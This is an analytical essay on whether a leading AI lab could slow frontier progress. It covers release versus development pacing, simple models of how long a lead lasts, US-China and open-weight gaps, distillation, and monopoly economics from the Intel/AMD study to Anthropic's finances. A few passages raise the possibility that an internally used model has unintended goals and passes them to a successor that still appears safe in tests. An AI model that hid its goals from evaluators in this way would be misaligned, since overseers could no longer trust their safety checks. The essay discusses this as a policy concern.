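# Whether a Dominant AI Lab Could Slow the Pace of Releases, and the Politics of a Long Plateau or a Rapid Takeoff

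## How a frontier model gets from training to release, and where it can be held back

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training one takes so much money and computing power that only a handful of companies do it. These companies, the frontier labs, decide when to start work on a new model, when their own staff may use it and when anyone else may. By the autumn of 2026, some of the people making those decisions wanted to slow down. Axios reported that September, in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, that executives and researchers increasingly believed no lab could safely slow the race on its own.

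Deliberately moving more slowly than one could is usually called pacing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI lab Anthropic, gives the word a fairly mild meaning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to have time to confirm it, but he does not want training or technical progress to halt. The effect of any such delay depends on when in a model's life it happens.

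### From pretraining to general release

This section follows Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives dates and reasons for most of the steps from training to release.

A model starts with pretraining, in which the lab runs an enormous amount of data through a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters until it predicts that data well. For Mythos Preview, the data included web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models had generated. Further training, called post-training, then turns the raw network into an assistant with the character and limits the company wants. Along the way, staff save snapshots of the model and test them. They also test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

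Then the lab's staff start using the model. Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before opening an early version to wide internal use, to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Internal use began on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. Anthropic therefore restricted the release to a small number of organizations that maintain important software, which got access for defensive work only, six weeks after staff did.

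Another nine weeks passed before Anthropic released a different model of the same class to the public. It launched Fable 5 on June 9 with safeguards against attacks on infrastructure and questions about sensitive biology, Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The stages do not always happen in sequence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products built on one underlying model. Fable carries the safeguards and goes to all users, while Mythos goes to organizations that have passed a vetting program. Internal use does not end at release either, and researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. Apollo Research (2025), a company that tests models for deceptive behavior, counts a deployment as internal only if the developer alone has access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in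 *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count any model that a lab uses for privileged work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The wider definition is more useful for questions of pace, because a lab can go on using a model to build the next one long after the public gets it.

| Stage | Who decides | What a delay there holds back |
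|---|---|---|
| Start of pretraining | The lab's leadership, which commits the computing power | The new capability itself, and later models that build on it |
| Post-training and testing | The lab, under its own safety policy | A usable model (the raw one already exists, and somebody could steal it) |
| Internal use | The lab | The successor, to the extent that the model would have helped to build it |
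| Restricted release | The lab, which picks the users; at times a government | Help for those users, such as people who defend software |
| General release | The lab; at times a government | Public access, revenue, and rivals' chance to learn from the model |

The company appears in every row, and it largely sets its own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published safety policy. These policies typically name dangerous capabilities and the conditions under which the company would stop a deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's published risk assessment. However, Anthropic's policy did not determine whether it released Mythos Preview, and the company noted that nothing in the policy required it to withhold the model.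 OpenAI's policy also applies before deployment. In a survey answer published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the company wrote that models at its "Critical" level of capability need extra safeguards during development, "regardless of whether or when they are externally deployed".

Governments mostly intervene at the end of this process. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the European Union's rules, two state laws and a federal bill. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use, but the risk summaries they require are periodic, and they leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The federal bill would apply only once a company released a system to outsiders. The interventions of 2026 also came late. Anthropic had to pull earlier Fable and Mythos models under government directives,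 according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026).

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a check at the point of release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it. METR compares AI development to work with dangerous pathogens, where researchers must take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results.

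### Release pacing and development pacing

A lab can pace releases, which delays access to its models, or pace development, which delays the capability itself. Pacing development means postponing training, or postponing the use of a new model to build the next one. Outsiders have difficulty telling which kind of pacing a lab is doing.

Suppose that a lab has one model on sale and finishes a new generation every four months, and that its staff use each generation to help build the next. The lab then stops releasing models for a year. Customers keep using the existing model and see no progress, but the lab completes three more generations internally, or more if each one speeds up work on the next. Computers that would have served the new models to customers can run experiments instead, and rivals cannot train their own systems on the new models' answers. When releases resume, the public gets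 at least three generations of progress at once.

Now suppose the lab stops building new models for the year and keeps selling the one it has. The headlines are the same, since no new model comes out. But in December the staff and the public are using the same model, and researchers everywhere have had twelve months to study it.

When a lab continues its work in private, outsiders lose information about that work as well as access to it. Kwon and Casper observe that information about a public model comes from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors. Internal use produces none of this, so regulators learn only what a company chooses, or is legally required, to tell them. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of release. The choices a lab makes at that stage determine which public systems will exist later, and when.

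Parts of the thought experiment have already happened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources. According to a Chinese account of that reporting, IT之家's *消息称OpenAI与Anthropic员工警告：内部AI模型能力过于强大，无法安全发布* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both have models far stronger than their public ones, and people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to go on training new ones at all. Internal use only would be the extreme form of release pacing, and ending training would be the extreme form of development pacing. The sources are anonymous, but there is some public evidence of the gap between internal and released models. Axios reports that in September OpenAI disclosed a proof of a Millennium Prize problem by an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which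 it had released five days earlier. IT之家 also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to work out the approach for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of these, 17 thought that labs or governments would increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for themselves. One reason, which came up in ten interviews, was that computing power is scarce, and whatever is used to serve customers can't be used for AI research at the same time. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the result is weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Labs have also kept releasing models quickly, which is consistent with the pressure for revenue that came up in ten interviews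 as a reason to release them.

How much progress a lab would make in a year of keeping its models private depends on how much those models speed up its work. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff using Mythos Preview, which does not mean that research goes four times as fast. In April, Anthropic still attributed the model's above-trend gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. By September, Amodei was writing that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation.

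If so, holding back release alone may do harm. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues roughly as follows. The model that a lab uses internally shapes its successor. If the internal model has unintended goals, or serves a small group of people, the successor may inherit them. A sufficiently capable successor could still appear safe in tests, and its usefulness would in any case create strong pressure to release it. The time to intervene is therefore before internal use, and a long delay before public release only leaves the public less prepared. The post tentatively advises against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

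There are good objections, several of which the post raises itself. Holding back a model probably does reduce misuse in the short run, and withholding Mythos Preview gave defenders of software a head start. Public release also lets other developers use a model for their own research or train on its outputs, which the post describes as plausibly the biggest downside of releasing. But if withholding a model slows rivals while the lab that built it carries on, release pacing can look like restraint while lengthening that lab's lead.

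Two recent proposals would directly restrict how labs use new models internally. Amodei has suggested a wait, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the model to be available to the public for at least 90 days before the lab uses it that way. Both rules would slow the sequence of models, and Patel's would also keep the public within one generation of the lab.

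### Who the frontier labs are

Field and colleagues use the term "frontier lab" only for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The labs' ranking in late 2026 depends on the test and the week. Souissi (2026), in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*, reports scores for the first week of November on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 59. Two days after that week ended, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which Gangwar describes as much better than any earlier Anthropic model, so it probably closed the one-point gap.

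Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, ranks the labs differently. In its ranking for November 16 to 22, as reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the top three places, Meta was fourth and Fable 5.2 was seventh. These votes measure which answers people prefer, which is not quite the same as what a model can do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compared Anthropic and OpenAI in late November and found them level on model scores and close in market value, with revenue running at about $81 billion and $70 billion a year, respectively. All of these rankings cover released models, so they don't show which lab is ahead internally.

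The strongest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and trail the leading models by some months. On the index where Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, scored 46.

### What makes a lab dominant

A lab's lead is the number of months the next-best developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. Benchmark scores alone do not give this number, because gaining one point may take a week or a few months. A lab is dominant if its lead is long enough for its own timing decisions to affect when the world gets a capability. OpenAI was in that position with GPT-4. It reports, in an account cited by Field and colleagues, that it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work before releasing the model. No rival had released anything as strong when GPT-4 came out in March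 2023, so the wait delayed everyone's access to that level of capability.

Google led by only one point in early November 2026. If it had withheld Gemini 4 Carbon, customers could have bought a model nearly as good from Anthropic the same day.

A monopoly is the only seller of a product. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. A dominant lab, by contrast, may have a dozen competitors selling weaker models.

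Market share can also be a misleading measure of capability. On November 30, Google's models drew more spending than Anthropic's on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models. Price and convenience affect spending there, so a company could rank first without having the most capable models.

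Nobody outside the labs can be sure whether any of them is dominant today. Even if one is, its influence has opposing effects. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull others toward safer practice, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

How much the timing matters depends on what kind of progress lies ahead. A takeoff is the passage from AI that automates much of AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts, and it is rapid if it takes months or a few years. The extreme case is what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems can build their own successors entirely. A plateau is a period of years in which frontier capability rises slowly, either because progress is hard or because developers or governments hold it back. People could easily confuse the two,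 since if a lab released nothing for a year, the public would see a plateau even if a takeoff were under way inside the lab.

Could a company with a clear lead slow the whole field, and would it choose to, given what its rivals would do and who else claims the right to decide? What can states, firms and citizens demand of one another when a few companies hold the strongest models, whether in a rapid takeoff or over a long plateau?

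## How much time a lead buys

A lab that slows down alone can delay the frontier by the length of its lead and no more, as long as its rivals keep up their usual speed. To see why, count capability in months of ordinary progress, so that a lab at normal speed gains one unit a month. Put the rival at 0 and the leader at L. If the leader slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed, then after t months the leader has reached L + st and the rival has reached t. The rival draws level when

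L + st = t, which gives t = L / (1 − s).

If the leader had kept going at full speed, it would have reached L + t by then. Instead both labs are at t, so the frontier is L months behind where it would have been. From then on the rival sets the frontier, and the former leader cannot delay it further by slowing down.

If a leader with a six-month lead drops to half speed while its rival continues at full speed, it stays in front for 12 months. In that time, the frontier advances by six months of normal progress instead of 12. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up in six months, and the frontier doesn't advance until then. Both choices delay the frontier by six months, so a milder slowdown only spreads the same delay over a longer period. A lab that only delays its releases faces the same limit, because customers can buy an equally good model from the rival about six months after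 the lab could have released its own.

If the rival slows down too, the delay is longer. If the leader drops to half speed and the rival to three quarters, the rival needs 24 months to catch up. By then the frontier is 12 months behind where it would have been at full speed, and the delay keeps growing as long as the rival stays below full speed.

The relevant lead is over the nearest developer that does not slow down. If one lab slowed down alone, that developer would be the next-best lab. If all the American labs slowed down together, it would be the best Chinese lab.

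### The gap between the top labs

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, came out in September 2024. At that rate, a month of progress is about 1.2 points.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in late April 2026, scores 159.4 in Epoch AI's table. The best models that Google, Anthropic and Meta were then selling to the public scored 2.7, 3.2 and 4.2 points lower. That puts the three companies roughly two to four months behind OpenAI, although the margins of error are so wide that even the order is uncertain. By the central estimates, Google took first place on February 19 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and lost it to OpenAI two weeks later. In early November, Google and Anthropic were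 one point apart on another index, which suggests that the leading companies were still close.

On these figures, a leader that stopped work in the spring would have delayed the frontier by about two months. That is less than the 15 weeks Anthropic took to go from the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview to the public release of a model in the same class.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to come from one company or a few, because training is expensive and serving another customer costs little. Only a few companies do make such models, but so far none has kept a long public lead.

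### The gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimates the abilities from all the results together, then looks for the date when the American frontier reached a given model's level.

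CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI had fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public. On one of the non-public tests, rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On one mathematics competition, both scored 96%. A test that both models nearly ace can't show much of a gap, so the choice of tests can easily change the estimated gap by several months.

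Percentage gaps also don't measure how long the slower side needs to catch up. Stanford's 2026 AI Index declared the gap between the US and China "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June.

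Two Chinese releases in the summer narrowed the gap on some measures. CAISI (2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to an American model from six months earlier, and similar in cyberattack skills to one from four months earlier. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026).

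A week later, the British and American government institutes published a less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models ran code of their own choosing on the target in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none. A country can apparently be level in one skill and many months behind in another, so no single value of L describes its position.

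If the lead is four to eight months, a complete stop by every American lab would delay the frontier by that long. Working at half speed would cause the same delay, spread over eight to 16 months.

### The gap between closed and open-weight models

This comparison involves many of the same Chinese models, but it matters for a different reason. Once anyone can download a model, the developer can no longer withdraw it, watch how people use it or keep its safeguards in place.

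According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. The average difference in score was 8 points. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost seven months, which is inconsistent with the four-month estimate.

Part of the reason is that models improve in jumps. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* uses a common measure of the lag, which is how many months earlier a closed model reached the open model's score. The open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, but it scored 153.5, so matching the two by date makes Kimi look better than it was. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored nearly 8 points higher.

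Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty hosting can make an open model look worse than it is.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattacks. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and a closed model from just under seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models, because it did not tune its setup to get the most out of them. It also warns against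 using the result to predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities for the newer GLM-5.3.

The institute describes this gap as preparation time for people who defend software. They can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get comparable models without safeguards. This preparation does not require the frontier to slow down.

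### Why hidden models make these figures unreliable

Every figure above leaves out unreleased models. In early March 2026, Anthropic's best public model was behind Google's and OpenAI's on the Epoch index, but Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. Anthropic may well have been ahead, unless OpenAI also had an unreleased model much stronger than its public one.

The error depends on how long each lab keeps a new model to itself:

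true lead = public lead + months the leader holds a model back − months the rival holds its own back.

If both labs wait three months to release a finished model, the gap between their releases matches the true lead. If the leader waits three and a half months, as Anthropic did, and the rival waits one, the true lead is two and a half months longer than it looks. If the rival waits longer than the leader, the true lead is shorter than it looks, and the apparent leader may not be ahead. Even a lab considering whether it can slow down without losing its lead doesn't know how long its rival waits.

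Hidden progress can also increase a firm's lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop. When each firm sees the other's capability only after a delay, a firm that breaks from a shared slowdown can build a larger lead before its rival can react.

### How a lead shrinks

So far we have assumed that the rival moves at a fixed speed, whatever the leader does. But a rival gets some of its speed by learning from the leader, so a leader that holds back its models may slow the rival down without any agreement. If withholding cuts the rival's speed by a fifth, a lab with a six-month lead that stops completely stays in front for 6/0.8 = 7.5 months and delays the frontier by the same amount. The length of the delay therefore depends a good deal on how much a rival can learn from the leader, and how.

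The most direct way is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Vipra and Korinek note that developers of open models were already doing this in 2023. The White House and all the leading American labs have accused Chinese companies of doing it illicitly, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. It doesn't take a huge amount of text. About 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

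Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Distilled models also tend to do worse outside the tests their developers aimed at. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the model's poor results on cyberattacks to an accusation that its developer, Moonshot, had distilled Anthropic's models. The link is plausible, but the results would look much the same if Moonshot had put less effort into cyber skills.

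Delaying a release works well against distillation of the newest model, but rivals can still train on the models already for sale. Blocking particular customers works less well. After American labs tightened their controls, Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries, according to a congressional report that ASIS International describes.

Ideas are harder to hold back, because researchers publish, talk to one another and change jobs whether or not a model is released. A delay does keep rivals from studying the finished product's behavior for clues to how the leader built it. But an employee who knows the method can still join another lab. Staff move in both directions, so the leader gains from this as well.

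Rivals can sometimes catch up quickly just because they know that something can be done. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs produced their own within months. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, in that one lab's success leads others to put serious effort into the same thing. A lab can prevent this only by keeping its success secret. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's capabilities on the day it announced the model, so rivals knew at once that such a model was possible.

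Even a rival that knows exactly what to do needs time for a new training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months. The leader normally makes further progress in that time, but it gives up that advantage if it has stopped.

A thief who copies a model's trained parameters gets the whole model at once, so the lab's lead over that thief falls to almost nothing, at least if the thief has the computing power to run it. Delaying training helps prevent this, but delaying only the release does little, because the parameters can be stolen as soon as the model is trained.

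Greater computing power helps a leader stay ahead. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. Epoch AI concludes that a computing advantage matters more than anything a follower can copy. It also expects the best-equipped labs to gain more as AI takes over research, because they can run more copies of better models. Such a leader would be pulling away from its rivals, so slowing down would delay the frontier by more than its current lead.

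### What a lead in months is worth

A six-month lead can mean a small or very large difference in capability, depending on how fast the field is moving. On the Epoch index, six months of progress is 7 points at the recent rate, but only 3 at the rate for models without reasoning, which is 6 points a year.

The difference is easier to picture using the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, a lead of L months means the leader's model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the rival's can. In November 2026, METR estimated that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The table compares that rate with a doubling every year.

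| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times as long | 1.1 times as long |
| 6 months | 3.2 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| 8 months | 4.7 times as long | 1.6 times as long |

Suppose the leader has a six-month lead and its model can do tasks that take a person 24 hours. At the faster rate, the rival's model can do tasks that take a person about seven and a half hours, or roughly one working day. At the slower rate, it can do 17-hour tasks, and many customers might not notice the difference.

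A lab that uses up a six-month lead by waiting to release a model delays a much larger jump in capability when progress is fast than when it's slow, but people get only six months to prepare either way. Fixing software, testing a model or passing a law doesn't necessarily get faster when AI progress does.

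## Whether a dominant lab would choose to slow down

A lab with a long lead would have time to test its models more carefully. It could also use the lead to make money. Economists have disagreed for decades about whether dominance makes a firm innovate faster or slower. Joseph Schumpeter linked market concentration to more innovation in 1942, and Kenneth Arrow argued the opposite in 1962. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, report that the evidence is mixed, partly because industries differ so much.

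### Old revenue and new rivals

Arrow's argument rests on what economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a lab makes $10 billion a year from its current model and would make $14 billion from a better one. The better model is worth only $4 billion a year to the lab, because most of the customers would have paid for the old one anyway. It is worth the full $14 billion to a newcomer that could use it to take over the market. If the better model cost $6 billion a year to develop, the newcomer would build it and the established lab wouldn't.

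This works only if the $10 billion is safe. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that if a rival might get the new product first, the leader can have more to lose than the rival has to gain. The invented figures below show annual profits in billions of dollars.

| Who has the better model | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Only the leader | 14 | 0 |
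| Only the rival | 3 | 8 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Suppose exactly one of the two companies will get the better model. The leader makes $14 billion a year if it wins and $3 billion if it loses, so winning is worth $11 billion a year to it. Winning is worth only $8 billion a year to the rival, so the leader will spend more to win. In general, the leader has the stronger incentive when one company alone would make more than two competing companies would make combined (here, 14 is more than 3 + 8). This is usually the case because competition pushes prices down.

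In AI, however, both companies can get the better model. A patent can keep a rival out for years, but a lab that releases first has an advantage only for the months until its rival catches up. Suppose the rival will release an equally good model in six months whatever the leader does. The leader makes $7 billion in those six months if it releases now, and $5 billion if it holds its finished model back. After that, both companies have the better model and each makes $6 billion a year either way, so waiting costs the leader $2 billion.

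If the leader had instead delayed development and needed six more months after the rival's release, it would sell an inferior product during those months and make $1.5 billion instead of $3 billion. The delay would then cost $3.5 billion in total, minus anything the leader saved by developing later. On these numbers, a leader that cares only about profit would rather delay a release than delay development.

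Both kinds of delay may hurt a lab more than this. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) notes that users' prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, and that customers find it hard to leave once an AI agent has learned their habits. A lab that releases late can therefore lose customers for good. A lab that puts off development also loses the new model's help in building the next one.

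Anthropic's results suggest that revenue from existing models is not very secure. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes the slower growth to a "rough patch" in the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals'. A lab with a longer lead would be less exposed to this risk, which is a good commercial reason to protect the lead.

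Even a lab without rivals might release too early. Vipra and Korinek suggest that concentration could let a lab take more account of safety risks, since competition pushes labs to release quickly and spend less on safety research. But a monopolist still has a reason to hurry if other people would bear most of the damage. In the model that Choi and colleagues use, its timing matches the public interest only if

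harm to others / harm to the company = benefit to customers / profit.

Suppose a safe model would bring the company $10 billion in profit and its customers $20 billion in benefits beyond what they pay. The company will release it at the right time if an accident would also cost everyone else twice what it costs the company. But if an accident would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $500 billion, the company will take far too much risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic has warned investors about losses on that scale, saying the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

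Choi and colleagues also find that a company may wait for a rival to release a similar model first, to learn whether it is safe. A dominant lab can't do this, because nobody else has a similar model yet.

### Intel with and without AMD

Goettler and Gordon studied the market for personal computer processors, where Intel was the long-standing leader and AMD its one serious rival. Together, the two companies sold 95% of these processors. The data cover 48 quarters, from 1993 to 2004, and include prices, production costs, sales, research spending, benchmark speeds and survey data on which processors people already owned.

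AMD was present throughout, so the researchers had to simulate a market without it. In their model, each company sets a price and a research budget every quarter. Successful research improves its processor by 20%, and a company that is behind is more likely to succeed because it can learn from the leader. Consumers decide whether to upgrade or keep what they have, knowing that better chips are on the way. Goettler and Gordon estimated seven parameters of this model by fitting its results to 15 figures from the real market, such as average prices and rates of improvement. Then they removed AMD and worked out how Intel and its customers would have behaved.

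| | Intel and AMD | Intel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per quarter that the best processor improves by 20% | 59.9% | 62.4% |
| Average price | $194 | $297 |
| Consumer surplus, long-run total | $2,978 billion | $2,857 billion |

Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD. A 20% improvement would have arrived every 4.8 months on average instead of every 5.0. But prices would have been about 50% higher, which would have lowered consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 4%, or $12 billion a year.

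The reason is that processors last a long time. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. Without AMD, Intel's only competitor would have been the chips it had already sold, so it would have needed to make better chips to persuade existing owners to upgrade. It could also have charged more for each upgrade, which would have made research more profitable.

AI labs mostly charge by the month or by usage, so a customer who is satisfied with last year's model keeps paying for it, whereas a satisfied owner of an Intel chip paid nothing more. The AI market is also growing quickly. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of a year earlier, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Goettler and Gordon find that if enough first-time buyers arrive, a monopolist innovates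 more slowly than two competing firms, because it can profit from those buyers without persuading anyone to upgrade. Both differences suggest that a dominant AI lab would have less reason to hurry than Intel did.

How easily rivals learn from the leader also matters, but its effect is less predictable. If the follower learns nothing, the companies compete fiercely at first, but a follower that falls far enough behind gives up, and the leader then cuts its research. If the follower learns about 40% as easily as estimated for Intel and AMD, two equal competitors innovate 11% faster than a monopolist. If it learns fully as easily as estimated, the leader innovates more when it is further ahead. AI labs learn a lot from one another, but without a comparable estimate for them, even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

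The effect was also small. A 4.2% difference turns 12 months of progress into about 12.5. A lab that halved its speed would be making a far larger change than the one Goettler and Gordon attribute to AMD. Their model also can't show whether a leader would hold back a finished product, because it assumes every improvement goes on sale the next quarter.

### Keeping a finished model in reserve

A lab with a finished model that nobody else can match doesn't have to sell it yet. It can keep selling its old model, without the new one cutting into those sales, and release the new one when a rival catches up.

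Such a reserve can also keep new companies out. Suppose a newcomer would have to spend $10 billion to train a model as good as the leader's public one. If the leader had nothing better, the newcomer could make $6 billion a year and recover its money in 20 months. If the leader responded within a week by releasing a much better model, the newcomer might make $1 billion a year until its own model was obsolete. Investors who expect that response won't put up the $10 billion.

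The threat only works if investors know or suspect that the reserve exists, so a lab that wanted to scare off newcomers would have a reason to publicize what its unreleased models can do. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed mathematical results from unreleased models. These disclosures may discourage newcomers whatever the companies intended, but scientific pride or a wish to warn people would explain them equally well.

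Established competitors are harder to discourage. Google can pay for training with revenue from its other businesses, and a government may fund a national lab even if the lab never makes a profit. The reserve also loses value as rivals improve, unless the dominant lab keeps adding to it.

Under this strategy, the public would see progress only at the nearest rival's pace. Fewer new companies would mean fewer labs to include in any agreement to slow down, but customers would pay more and wait longer. Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to watch for leaders that keep newcomers out, for example by temporarily setting very low prices. An authority would have trouble objecting to the release of a model held in reserve, since competition is normally supposed to produce better products.

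### Quarterly losses and long commitments

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. An update showed third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company attributed the loss mainly to the high price of computing power bought on short-term contracts. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit. Most of the $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

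Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes that before approving a launch, a lab's board should ask what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic's figures allow a rough answer. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its operating expenses for the quarter were $17.5 billion. With no revenue for 90 days, it would use up about 12% of those reserves. Adding a quarter of the $70 billion in long-term spending commitments due within 12 months would at most double that figure. A delayed release would cost much less, because customers would keep paying for the existing models.

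A slowdown lasting years would be harder to pay for. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, before any other expenses, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing. But sales could grow for years without better models, because many firms have yet to make much use of the existing ones. The greater danger to Anthropic would be rivals catching up and cutting their prices.

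Slower development could even improve Anthropic's quarterly results. If the company trained fewer models, it could give up some of its expensive short-term computing power or use it to serve paying customers. But it would still have its commitments for later years, which it made expecting growth.

Rivals will face similar questions from shareholders. Parekh describes Anthropic's planned listing as AI's second very large one, after SpaceX's in June, and reports that OpenAI expects to follow in 2027. But shareholders can't simply order Anthropic to speed up. Mowshowitz expects its founders to keep control through a special share. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also has to weigh shareholders' interests against its stated mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that this may lead some investors to value the stock less. A lower share price makes raising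 money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares, so investors can put pressure on the company without a vote.

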